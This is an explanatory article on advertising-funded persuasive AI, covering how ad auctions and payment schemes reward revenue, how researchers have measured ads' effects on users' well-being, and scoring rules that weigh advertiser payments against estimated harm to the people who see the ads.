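# Persuasive AI paid by advertising, and how it can be made to weigh user well-being

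## An agent paid for each advertisement it shows

A persuasive agent is an AI system that chooses or words messages to influence what a person does or believes. The kind most people encounter daily picks advertisements. When somebody searches the web, scrolls a social feed or shops online, software selects a few ads from a very large stock, and the businesses whose ads appear pay the software's operator, the company that runs it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have recently begun to show ads too. Operators build these agents to estimate what an ad will earn. It is partly an engineering question, and partly one for economics and moral philosophy, whether an agent could also estimate how an ad affects the person who sees it and act on that estimate.

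### From question to payment

When someone searches Google for "running shoes for bad knees", Google runs a separate auction for each place on the page where ads can appear. The system finds all the ads whose keywords match the search and drops the ineligible ones, such as those aimed at another country or in breach of a policy. It ranks the rest by a score that combines the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the person's location and device, the time of day and other factors. Ads below a minimum quality threshold do not appear. Showing the winning ad once counts as one "impression". If the person clicks and the advertiser has agreed to pay for clicks, Google charges the advertiser, often less than it bid.

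A social feed works similarly, except that the user hasn't asked a question. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes a LinkedIn campaign with a budget of $1,000, aimed at machine learning engineers. When a member with that job title logs in, the system retrieves the campaign along with others that fit. A model predicts how likely the member is to click, and a bidding algorithm sets a bid based on the remaining budget and any limit the advertiser has set, such as $2 a click. *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* (2025) describes the display advertising system of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, which narrows billions of candidate ads in stages to the tens that reach a user.

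One of the most widely used ranking scores is effective cost per mille, or eCPM: the revenue that the operator expects from a thousand displays of an ad. For an ad that pays by the click,

eCPM = 1,000 × probability of a click × bid per click.

If a shoe shop bids $2 per click and one viewer in a hundred is likely to click, its eCPM is $20. An insole maker that bids only 60 cents, with five likely clicks in a hundred, has an eCPM of $30 and wins. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes the same logic in general form. The system combines the bid with the probability of the result the advertiser asked for into an "effective bid", which does not include the effect on the man's knees.

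Three parties have a stake in each ad. The user wants shoes that don't hurt and did not come for the ads. The advertiser wants a sale, a visit or a place in the user's memory, and wants to pay less for it than it is worth to the business. The operator wants revenue both this year and later, so it has some reason to care whether users come back. If the ad appears on a website that the operator doesn't own, the site's publisher has a stake as well. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* claims that everyone gains from the auction, including users, because they see the ads most relevant to them. This is partly true, since a relevant ad is less annoying and sometimes helpful. But users don't bid, so their interests count only as far as the quality score tracks them. Chen notes that for a campaign that seeks clicks, that score can simply be the predicted chance of a click.

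### What each way of paying rewards

Advertisers can pay for displays, for clicks or for sales, and Google's *Determine a bid strategy based on your goals* matches each to a purpose. Payment per thousand displays suits an advertiser who wants people to know about something. Google's example is an ad for a free concert in Paris, which tells people the date and place without their needing to click. Payment per click suits a business that wants visitors on its site. Payment per "conversion", meaning a purchase or another action such as filling in a form, suits a business that wants customers.

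The advertiser chooses what to pay for, and that choice also determines what earns the operator money. At $10 per thousand displays, each display earns one cent. A session with six ads therefore earns 6 cents and a session with two earns 2, a difference of $40,000 over a million sessions, regardless of how the ads affect the user. The operator can go from two ads to six by showing ads more often, or by keeping the user three times as long at the same rate.

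Payment per click spares users some irrelevant ads, because an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, but it also rewards tempting ones. At 50 cents a click, an ad that 2% of viewers click earns an average of one cent per display. If a new headline raises that share to 4%, the ad earns two cents per display, even if all the additional visitors leave disappointed after five seconds.

A purchase is better evidence than a click that the user wanted the product, because it costs the user money. But paying the operator per sale rewards pressuring users to buy. With a $20 commission and one buyer per thousand viewers, the operator earns an average of 2 cents per display. If a countdown clock beside the price raises that to two buyers per thousand, the operator earns 4 cents, even if the second buyer never uses the product. Paying only for purchases kept past the return period would remove some of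 this incentive, but people also keep many things they regret buying.

These differences are smaller than they look, because the operator has limited ad space and compares offers by their expected revenue per display. An agent that ranks ads by eCPM gives equal value to one cent for a display, 50 cents for a click with a 2% chance, and $20 for a sale with a 1 in 2,000 chance. Showing more ads therefore tends to bring in more money under all three arrangements, even if a sixth ad draws fewer clicks than the first.

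Alibaba's engineers changed an early stage of ad selection to take bids into account as well as likely clicks. *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* reports that platform revenue rose 4.32% and revenue per thousand displays rose 3.78%, while the click rate rose only 0.31%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from ads that pay more per click. These results count as an improvement in this setting, though none of them measures whether shoppers were better off.

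### A recommender with a paying third party

An agent of this kind is a recommender system, an AI system that selects items for each user based on the user's past behaviour and attributes and on features of the items. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) includes ad targeting in this category, along with social media, news, music and online shopping. Recommenders often work without a query, as in the case of the LinkedIn ad. An ad beside search results is a mixed case, since it responds to a query but also draws on what the system knows about the person.

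An agent that chooses ads differs from other recommenders in where its money comes from. A music service funded by subscriptions loses money if its recommendations drive subscribers away. But an ad sold per display earns money even if it benefits no one, because a third party pays for the placement. Improving a service's feed does not necessarily improve its ads, either. Stray and colleagues point out that services funded by advertising often use one recommender for content and another for ads, with different objectives.

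Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it affects or serves value, and not a poor substitute. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) starts from a narrower formula, in which a system's behaviour should match the values of the "principal" it acts for. This doesn't settle whose values an ad-choosing agent should match, because the operator deploys it, the advertiser pays and the user is affected by its choices. An agent that raises revenue as instructed is well aligned with its operator. The paper therefore widens the aim for recommenders to include the goals of users, designers and society as a whole.

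The poor substitute is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what is wanted. Clicks were an early one. Recommenders tuned to show whatever people were most likely to click rewarded attention-grabbing titles, whether or not the content was good, and this led to clickbait. Designers responded with other measures, such as how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the list. But Stray and colleagues warned in a 2021 paper that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction, which is harder to measure. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook adjusted several of its recommenders towards "meaningful social interactions", an explicit proxy for well-being. When the paper appeared, no one had published the effects of this change on users.

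### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly, is any attempt to influence what someone does or believes without using force. An ad that gives the true price and weight of a shoe persuades by informing. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

Philosophers disagree about anything more exact than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance because the person does not notice the influence. Nagging is hard to fit into this view because people notice it. Others define manipulation as trickery that gives someone a false belief or a misplaced emotion, as when cigarette ads linked the vitality of the Marlboro man to a product that causes lung cancer. A third group defines it as pressure that falls short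 of coercion. The difference matters to engineers, as the countdown clock shows. If the offer really does end at midnight, a filter that looks for false claims will let the clock through, but the clock might still be manipulative under an account based on pressure.

Scholars also disagree about how much advertising manipulates people. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two opposing views: Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate its power. Both wrote before real-time bidding on single displays, which Chen dates to 2009. Their conclusions were about ads shown to a whole readership, so they apply only in part to an agent that can pick a different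 ad for each reader and learn from the response.

An agent that only avoided manipulation would also lack a measure of the user's well-being, because manipulation and harm don't always occur together. A guilt trip may get a man to see a doctor in time, and a completely honest ad may sell him something that spoils his year.

### Three accounts of the user's good

In philosophy, a person's well-being is how well their life goes for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories into hedonism (how life feels), desire theories (whether one gets what one wants) and objective list theories (whether one has things that are good for a person, such as friendship or knowledge).

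A woman sees an ad for a puzzle game, installs the game, and plays for an hour most evenings over three months. She enjoys nearly all of it, but then she deletes the game and wishes she had never started. The ad's effect on her well-being is how much better or worse her life went than it would have if she hadn't seen the ad, so it depends partly on what she would otherwise have done with those evenings.

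For a hedonist, only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. If the user would otherwise have watched dull television, the ad did her good, and her regret reduces that benefit only slightly.

The simplest desire theory also counts the ad as good for her, because each evening she wanted to play and did. This account is the closest to the data an operator already holds, because economists found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows its weakness. A free drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, and severe suffering if the dose doesn't come. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, taking the drug is an excellent idea. A game whose daily rewards create the desire it then satisfies is a mild version of the same problem. Desire theorists have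 replied by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by asking what a person would want if fully informed. On either version, the ad counts as bad for the woman if what she most wanted from those months was to finish her dissertation.

On an objective list theory, whether the ad was good for her depends on what the game displaced or brought. If she neglected her friends for three months, that counts against the ad even if she enjoyed every minute of the game. If she played with her sister and they grew closer, the ad may have been good for her despite her regret. The usual objection is that such lists are elitist, and it is especially strong when a company writes the list for millions of strangers. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the goods on the list count only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

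The accounts of well-being agree about many ads. On all of them, the ad for a fraudulent loan is bad and the ad for an insole that stops the pain is good. They differ over things that people enjoy now and regret later, so using mood ratings there favors hedonism, while using a log of choices favors the simplest desire theory. The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues suggests a measure closer to informed desire. The service would show users a summary of the past month's recommendations and of how they used it, give them time to reflect, and ask how well it matched their goals. Versions of this in the technology industry are called "the regret test".

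To take the user's well-being into account, the agent would need to estimate how the ad is likely to change this woman's next three months, and a click provides very little information about that. It would have to weigh that estimate against the payment, with the option of leaving the ad space empty. Its reward, the quantity it is trained to increase, would have to fall when an ad leaves her worse off, even if the advertiser has paid in full.

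## Estimating what an advertisement does to the person who sees it

The ad's effect on the well-being of the woman who installed the puzzle game is W₁ − W₀, where W₁ is how well her life goes if she sees the ad and W₀ is how well it goes if she doesn't. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can measure the effect on her directly.

An operator can still estimate the average effect over many people. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't gives a misleading estimate, because the agent did not choose its viewers at random. An agent that ranks ads by expected revenue shows payday loans mostly to people who are likely to click on them, and many of those people are already short of money. Three months later they will be worse off than people who didn't see the ad, even if it had no effect. The same error makes ads for running shoes appear to improve heart health, because people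 who already exercise are more likely to see them.

Random assignment solves this problem. Each time the agent selects a new person for the ad, the system decides at random whether to show it, with even odds. The two groups start out with the same debts, habits and prospects on average, so if their lives later differ by more than chance would explain, the ad is the cause. The average for the group that doesn't see the ad, called the holdout group, stands in for W₀.

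The estimated effect of an ad depends on what the holdout group, the people who aren't shown it, sees instead. If they see the next-best ad, the experiment compares two ads, and both may be harmful. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) points out that most studies of advertising have this design, so they don't show what would happen if people saw less advertising.

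An operator that wants to measure slow effects also has to keep each person in the same group for months. If the system randomised each display separately, the same person could miss the ad on Monday and see it on Tuesday. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarised a workshop with staff from seven large platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They report that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, and compare users with a holdout group over six to twelve months.

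### What clicks, complaints and surveys capture

The operator then has to decide what to compare between the two groups. It already records clicks for every display, but a click shows only that the ad drew someone in, and people can even click more on things they dislike. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 post by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later tell the company they dislike them.

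When a user hides or closes an ad, the operator learns that the ad annoyed them. *The Cost of Annoying Ads* suggests that websites offer a button to replace an ad, since anyone who presses it would apparently prefer a random ad to the one shown. Users often ignore such controls, but Cunningham and colleagues report that when people do use them, the results agree well with surveys and other measures of quality. A bigger problem is that people hide the ads that irritate them, which aren't always the ads that harm them. For example, a man with a gambling problem may hide every insurance ad but never hide an ad for a casino.

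Returning a product takes some effort, so a return is good evidence that the product disappointed the buyer. But the operator often doesn't learn of returns made to the shop. Returns also don't cover losses such as a lost bet or a wasted evening, and they provide no information about the large majority of people who saw the ad and bought nothing.

Operators can use surveys to learn things their records don't show. In an "item-level" survey, users answer a question about one thing on the screen, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Platforms typically send them to a random sample, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an advantage over likes and hides, because most of that data comes from a small minority of very active users. The drawback is timing, because a woman who answers seconds after seeing the ad for the puzzle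 game can only report whether it looked fun.

Asking her about regret some weeks later comes closer to measuring what she would want if fully informed. But by then she may have forgotten that an ad led her to the game, and she has to guess how she would otherwise have spent the time. Regret is also a poor guide to small harms, such as a slightly worse mood after an hour of flashing banners.

Economists often prefer to measure in money, using the smallest payment for which a person would give up a service for a fixed period. They call this willingness to accept. It covers everything the user gets from the service, pleasant and unpleasant, and a dollar figure is convenient for an agent that has to compare harm with revenue. But it values the service, not the rest of the user's life, and a rich person will usually demand more than a poor one for the same loss.

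### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a small random group of its users, 0.5% of the total in 2022. The company assigns people to this group when they sign up and doesn't tell them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used this group to measure how much advertising lowers Facebook's value to its users.

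In March and April 2022, they surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, of whom 39,717 saw the normal ads and 13,449 saw almost none. The researchers offered each person one of nine amounts between $5 and $100, chosen at random, to stop using Facebook for a month. Participants knew they might get what they chose, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In total, 113 people left Facebook for the month and received over $14,400. Because the amounts varied at random, the researchers could estimate the amount at which half of each group would accept.

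This median was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25, so the data are compatible with a modest harm, no effect or a small benefit. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, about 10% of the service's value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that either the harm is small or useful ads make up for it.

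People who saw ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. An operator that used time on the platform as a proxy for well-being would have concluded that the ads clearly harmed users. The researchers suggest the simpler explanation that ads draw people away from Facebook.

The finding of no difference is weaker for some groups than for the whole sample. In the United States, where the median was $52.90 without ads, the interval runs from a loss of $12.82 to a gain of $4.07, so a loss of almost a quarter of the value remains possible. The survey also went only to people who had used Facebook within the past month, so the group with ads excluded any users whom ads had driven away for good. The study compared normal advertising with almost none, without varying how precisely Facebook targeted the ads or, as other experiments have done, how many it showed.

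Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and held a financial interest in it, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. These ties don't undermine the random assignment, but nobody outside Meta can repeat the experiment without its help. *American Economic Review: Insights* later published a version with 53,083 users (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025), with the same title and main result.

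### More ads on a search engine

People may even welcome ads on a search engine. Sahni and Zhang analysed a two-month experiment in which a large search engine varied the prominence of ads for 3.3 million people in the United States. One group saw the usual pages. For the other, the engine moved ads that had barely qualified for the main column to the side and replaced them with ordinary search results. The group with the usual pages saw 20% more ads in the main column and made 2.47% more searches.

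Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this result as higher satisfaction, but the experiment measured how much people used the search engine, and nobody asked them how satisfied they were. In *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, which Kinni (2024) wrote for Stanford's business school, Sahni says he and Zhang assumed that people use a product more when they like it. This isn't obvious for a search engine, because people also search again when the first page of results doesn't help.

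Some details support the researchers' interpretation. Users shown more ads also began more separate sessions, which failed searches don't explain well. The effect was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine and could presumably switch easily. It also appeared at least a day after the increase in ad clicks, as it would if people came back because they had found something useful.

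Sahni and Zhang think that the ads filled a gap in the ordinary results. Search engines judge a website partly by how many other sites link to it, so a good new site ranks low until others notice it, but its owner can buy an ad to reach searchers sooner. In the experiment, the newest tenth of websites received 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. But the experiment compared the weakest ads in the main column with the results that replaced them, for people who were looking for something, so it provides little evidence about an ad that interrupts someone reading a friend's news.

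### Annoyance, regret and mood

Goldstein and colleagues estimated the monetary cost of distracting ads. They asked people to rate real display ads and picked the ten most and ten least annoying. Then they hired 1,223 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to sort emails for 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 cents per email. Each email appeared beside two annoying ads, two innocuous ads or blank space, and workers could stop whenever they liked. Workers shown blank space viewed 25% more emails than those shown annoying ads, and those shown innocuous ads viewed 19% more. The difference between innocuous ads and no ads was not statistically significant.

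The variation in pay makes it possible to express this in dollars. A raise of 0.2 cents per email led people to view 16.58 more emails, and removing the annoying ads led them to view 12.68 more. Removing the ads therefore had the same effect as a raise of

0.2 × 12.68 / 16.58 = 0.153 cents per email,

or $1.53 per thousand pages. Since each page had two ads, this is about 76 cents per thousand displays. In Microsoft's *The Dollar Cost of Annoying Display Ads*, Goldstein said that at market rates these ads would have lost money compared with showing none. The figure covers only the nuisance of looking at the ads while doing a dull job. It leaves out anything that happens after a purchase.

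Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024) did ask about purchases and mood. For *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, a preliminary draft, they paid people in the United States to change their browsers for four weeks. Among participants without an ad blocker, half installed one, and among those who already had one, half removed it. The researchers excluded the roughly half of people who demanded more than $20.30 to make the change, so the results don't cover those with the strongest feelings about ads. In total, 370 people completed the experiment.

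Installing an ad blocker lowered regret about recent purchases by 0.352 standard deviations and negative feelings by 0.391 among participants who had not used one before. (A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from one person to another.) An index of positive feelings did not improve. Participants who removed their blocker seem to have become less satisfied with recent purchases, though this result was only marginally significant, and their mood did not change detectably.

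The draft's results call for caution for several reasons. Leaving aside exposure to ads, it gives 24 estimates of how four weeks with or without a blocker affected people's experiences and attitudes. Three are statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. Of the 108 people asked to install a blocker, 31 did not finish, compared with 9 of the 113 in the comparison group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. Unlike the Facebook users, participants also knew whether they had a blocker, and they may have expected to feel better. A blocker also speeds up web pages, which could improve someone's mood regardless of what the ads were for.

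### Ad spending and life satisfaction across countries

In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) combined national figures on yearly ad spending with surveys of slightly more than 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. Respondents rated their life satisfaction on a four-point scale. After adjusting for age, marriage, unemployment, national income, lasting differences between countries and other factors, the researchers found that life satisfaction tended to fall in the years after ad spending rose.

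By their estimate, a doubling of ad spending goes with a fall of 0.09 points, about half the difference between married and unmarried people. This seems slightly too high, because the estimate comes from a coefficient of −0.097 on the natural logarithm of three years' spending, and 0.097 × ln 2 is about 0.07. Even 0.07 would be a large effect for something most people barely notice.

But no one assigned ad spending to countries at random, so something else that spread at the same time, such as consumer credit, could have raised ad spending and lowered satisfaction later. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't allow a strict causal conclusion. When they split the spending by medium, only newspaper and magazine advertising had large negative associations with satisfaction. That is odd if advertising lowers satisfaction by making people want things, because television should do that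 at least as well. Their breakdown did not include the internet.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. The payment people demanded shows how much they value Facebook, and the number of searches shows how much they use a search engine. In the ad-blocker experiment and the national surveys, people answered questions about their lives. An ad can damage someone's life without changing how much they value the service that showed it. A man who takes out a ruinous loan after seeing an ad in his Facebook feed may still value Facebook as much as before, because his friends are there and he may want to talk to them even more.

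Averages also hide harms that are rare and severe. Suppose an ad for a predatory loan leads one viewer in a thousand into a debt that lowers his well-being by two standard deviations, while the other 999 ignore the ad. The average effect is then 0.002 standard deviations, which none of these experiments could detect. The median valuation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report would hardly change. But if 100 million people saw the ad, 100,000 of them would be seriously harmed. To detect this, an operator would have to look for the harm itself, for instance by comparing loan defaults in the two groups or by testing the ad separately on people who are already in debt.

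The ads people saw also differed, and a study that began recently may help with this. *Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026), an experiment registered in August 2026, randomly assigns people to three months of ordinary browsing with display ads blocked, with ads that ignore their personal data, or with personalised ads. An earlier registration, *An Experimental Infrastructure to Investigate the Impact of Online Tracking* (Acquisti and Cheyre, 2025), describes plans to measure satisfaction with purchases, browsing and the ads themselves. A study that combined these three groups with those measures could show whether targeting helps people find better products or only gets them to buy more.

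### Choices and reflective wants

The results for Facebook and the search engine depend on people's choices to take or refuse a payment, or to come back or stay away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that choices can mislead even an operator that cares only about its users' well-being. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

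The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item in a feed is so tempting that the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to go on. It gets an average value v from each item while it still wants to be there, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

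The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost W each and bring no benefit. The net value of a visit is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Suppose that W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The reflective self wants ten items and would gain 5 from them. If p = 0.5, the user sees 11 items on average and gains 4. If the platform finds more tempting items and p rises to 0.8, the user sees 14 items and gains only 1. Anyone who looked only at session length would think the service had improved. Once p exceeds 5/6, a visit does more harm than good, and a user who can foresee this stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

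Longer sessions aren't always a bad sign in this model. If the items become more tempting because they are better, v rises along with p and the user may gain. But the platform sees a longer session whether or not v has risen. The model is about posts and videos, but the same reasoning applies to an ad that gets an impulsive click. The model also assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the person, whereas a hedonist would judge by how much the guest enjoyed the chips.

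Surveys of how ads affect people have their own biases. Sahni and Zhang studied behaviour instead because people misremember the ads they have seen and may misjudge what those ads were worth to them. Reported satisfaction can also be misleading. Stray and colleagues cite research in which "placebo" controls, settings that had no effect on what a service showed, could still raise users' satisfaction. After four weeks with an ad blocker, participants in the study by Lin and colleagues agreed less with statements about the benefits of advertising, but they may have learned something about ads or simply got used to not having them.

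The offer in the Facebook study is a compromise between the two methods. People choose with real money at stake, but they choose once, for a whole month, and not while scrolling. Even this choice may not reveal what is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. If those results hold, people may demand about $32 a month to give up something they wouldn't be worse off without.

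An ad can also change the wants we use to judge its effect on the buyer. *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, a 2024 economics paper, therefore distinguishes between judging a purchase by what the buyer wanted before the ad and by what she wants afterwards. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $80, and an ad raises the most a woman would pay for them from $60 to $100. If she buys them, she loses $20 judged by her earlier wants and gains $20 judged by her later ones. More data won't settle which figure to use, because both are correct for the same purchase.

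### How many people a single ad needs

Whatever outcome the operator picks, an agent that chooses between individual ads needs an estimate for each one, and most of the effects are probably tiny. To detect an average effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. They add up to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the standard error of their estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, by the same number to get the figure of $3.18.

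| Average effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.002 | 3.9 million |

A 0.01 standard deviation drop in well-being hardly matters to one person on one occasion, but people see many ads. If the effects simply added up, a hundred such ads would lower someone's well-being by one standard deviation.

The 157,000 people in each group also have to answer the survey. If 2% of recipients respond, the operator needs nearly 8 million people in each group. Most campaigns are far too small for this. At $10 per thousand displays, a budget of $1,000 buys 100,000 displays in total. Asking people the same questions before the experiment helps, since it removes some of the variation between them. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls by about half.

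Most of the difficulty comes from viewers who ignore the ad. If one viewer in a hundred buys the product, and the purchase lowers a buyer's well-being by one standard deviation, viewers' average well-being falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. Surveying only the buyers could bias the comparison, because the ad influences who buys. Without the ad, perhaps only people who really needed the product would have found it. Buyers who saw the ad would then differ from buyers who didn't, even if the ad was shown at random.

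The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the size of the effects in the ad-blocker study. The standard errors for regret and negative feelings were about 0.17, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger. When a study this small finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too large, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

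### Pooling ads and predicting late outcomes

Part of the solution is to study ads in groups, so that no single ad needs a large audience. Goldstein and colleagues did this when they compared ten annoying ads with ten innocuous ones. An operator could similarly withhold a whole category, such as payday loans or puzzle games, from a random group of users for a year. If it tested 500 loan ads with 2,000 people per group for each, the pooled comparison would have a million people per group, enough to detect an average effect of 0.004 standard deviations.

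The agent can then combine the average for the category with whatever it knows about the individual ad. Suppose that loan ads lower well-being by 0.02 standard deviations on average, and that the true effects of individual ads typically differ from this average by about 0.01. A test of one lender's ad with 2,200 people per group gives an estimate of +0.04, with a standard error of 0.03. The standard method weights the two figures according to how reliable they are. The ad's own result gets a weight of 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.03²) = 0.1, so the combined estimate is

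0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × (−0.02) = −0.014.

This is a sensible guess, but it underrates an honest credit union, which is judged by the record of other lenders in its category until many people have seen its ad. It also overrates the worst lender in the category. Narrower categories, for example by interest rate as well as product, would reduce both errors but leave less data for each category.

The remaining problem is delay, because the agent has to choose an ad in a fraction of a second and regret may take three months to appear. An operator could survey a small random sample of users after three months and train a model to predict their answers from early signals, such as a hidden ad, a returned product or a game deleted within a week. The agent could then use the predictions for everyone else. YouTube already does something similar with surveys about videos, training a model on the answers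 to predict how all the other users would have responded.

Such predictions are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation. Averaged over a million people, even weak predictions can show that one category of ads is worse than another if the errors cancel out, but the errors may not cancel out. Cheerful people give high ratings to almost everything, so a model can predict ratings well by recognising cheerful people, without learning anything about ads. To avoid this, the operator has to train the model on the difference in answers between people who saw an ad and similar people in a holdout group.

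The early signals also have to reflect whatever produces the late effect. A loan with low payments for the first six months will look harmless in any signal from the first three months. Platforms have seen early results reverse even for something as simple as usage. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users who had some of the filters that push down low-quality posts, including clickbait, switched off. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube reduced the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of the holdout group by three months. An agent trained on the first few weeks would have misjudged the long-term effect in both cases.

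## Weighing the payment against the effect on the user

An agent that has an estimate of each ad's effect still needs a rule for comparing that estimate with the money. The simplest rule adds the two together:

score = payment + λ × estimated well-being effect.

The agent shows the ad with the highest score if that score is above zero, and otherwise leaves the space empty. The exchange rate λ is how much payment the agent gives up to gain one unit of user well-being. If payment and well-being are both measured in cents per display, an agent with λ = 1 gives up one cent of payment for one cent's worth of benefit to the user. An agent with λ = 0 ranks ads by payment alone.

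Suppose a loan, a phone game and a pair of running shoes compete for one space.

| Ad | Payment | Effect on user | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 5 | −9 | 3.2 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Phone game | 3 | −0.5 | 2.9 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Running shoes | 2 | +1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The loan scores highest until λ reaches about 0.24, where 5 − 9λ falls to 3 − 0.5λ. The game then scores highest until λ reaches about 0.67, and above that the shoes do. Switching from the loan to the game costs the operator 2 cents and improves the effect on the user by 8.5 cents. Switching from the game to the shoes costs 1 cent and improves the effect by only 1.5 cents. Even a low λ therefore removes the worst ad, as long as something better is available.

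Engel and Chickering (2008), in *Incorporating User Utility Into Sponsored-Search Auctions*, proposed a rule of this kind for search engines. In one version, a user who clicks an ad and finds the page relevant gains 0.6 units, a user who clicks and finds it irrelevant loses 0.4, and a user who looks at the ad without clicking loses 0.05. The search engine then decides how many cents a unit is worth. Suppose it chooses 30 cents, and that one in twenty people who look at an ad click on it and half of those find the page relevant. The expected effect per person is

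0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) = −0.0425 units,

or about −1.3 cents. The advertiser therefore has to bid at least 25.5 cents per click for the ad to appear at all. Most of the cost comes from the 95% of people who look at the ad and get nothing from it. In a more general version, the search engine also gives up a fraction of its revenue, so it protects users more when more money is at stake.

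The researchers simulated the rule with 2,557 real bids for 470 searches on Microsoft's search engine, and varied the value of a unit from 0 to 99 cents. Raising it to about 30 or 40 cents made the ads much more relevant with little loss of revenue. A version that never assigned a negative effect did worse, because it never left an ad space empty. But the researchers measured relevance by how closely the advertiser's page resembled the ordinary search results, so a payday lender's page would score very well for the search "quick cash".

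### Fixing the price or fixing the outcome

An operator may find it easier to say how well its users should fare than to choose λ. It can then maximise revenue subject to a constraint, such as an average effect on users of at least zero.

If the same three ads compete for every space, the operator could satisfy this constraint by always showing the shoes, for 2 cents per display. The operator earns more by showing the game in two spaces out of three and the shoes in the third. The average effect is then zero, and the average payment is 2.67 cents.

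This constraint implies a value of λ. To raise the average effect by 0.15 cents, the operator has to switch one display in ten from the game to the shoes, which costs it an average of 0.1 cents per display. Each extra cent of effect therefore costs the operator 0.1 / 0.15, or about 0.67 cents, and 0.67 is also the λ at which the game and the shoes tie. Economists call this a shadow price, and it is lower when the constraint is looser. If the operator requires an average effect of only −3 cents, it mixes loans with games, and λ is about 0.24. If it requires only −10 cents, it can show the loan in every display, and λ is zero.

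The two methods give different results when the market changes. Suppose the operator has set λ at 0.5, so the game has the highest score, and lenders then raise their payment from 5 cents to 8. The loan's score rises to 3.5, it replaces the game in every space, and the average effect falls from −0.5 to −9. If the operator had instead required an average of at least −0.5, the game would still be shown. But in a month when nearly all the available ads are slightly harmful, the constraint might force the operator to give up a lot of revenue for a very small improvement, which a fixed λ would not require.

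### Ads that no payment should buy

At λ = 0.5 the loan still scores 0.5, so the agent shows it whenever it is the only candidate. This could happen often to a man with a poor credit record, because few other advertisers want to reach him. Any λ above 0.56 would exclude the loan at its current payment, but a lender that makes more from each borrower can pay more. For every value of λ, some payment outweighs the harm. A constraint on the average doesn't rule the loan out either, as long as enough other people see ads for shoes.

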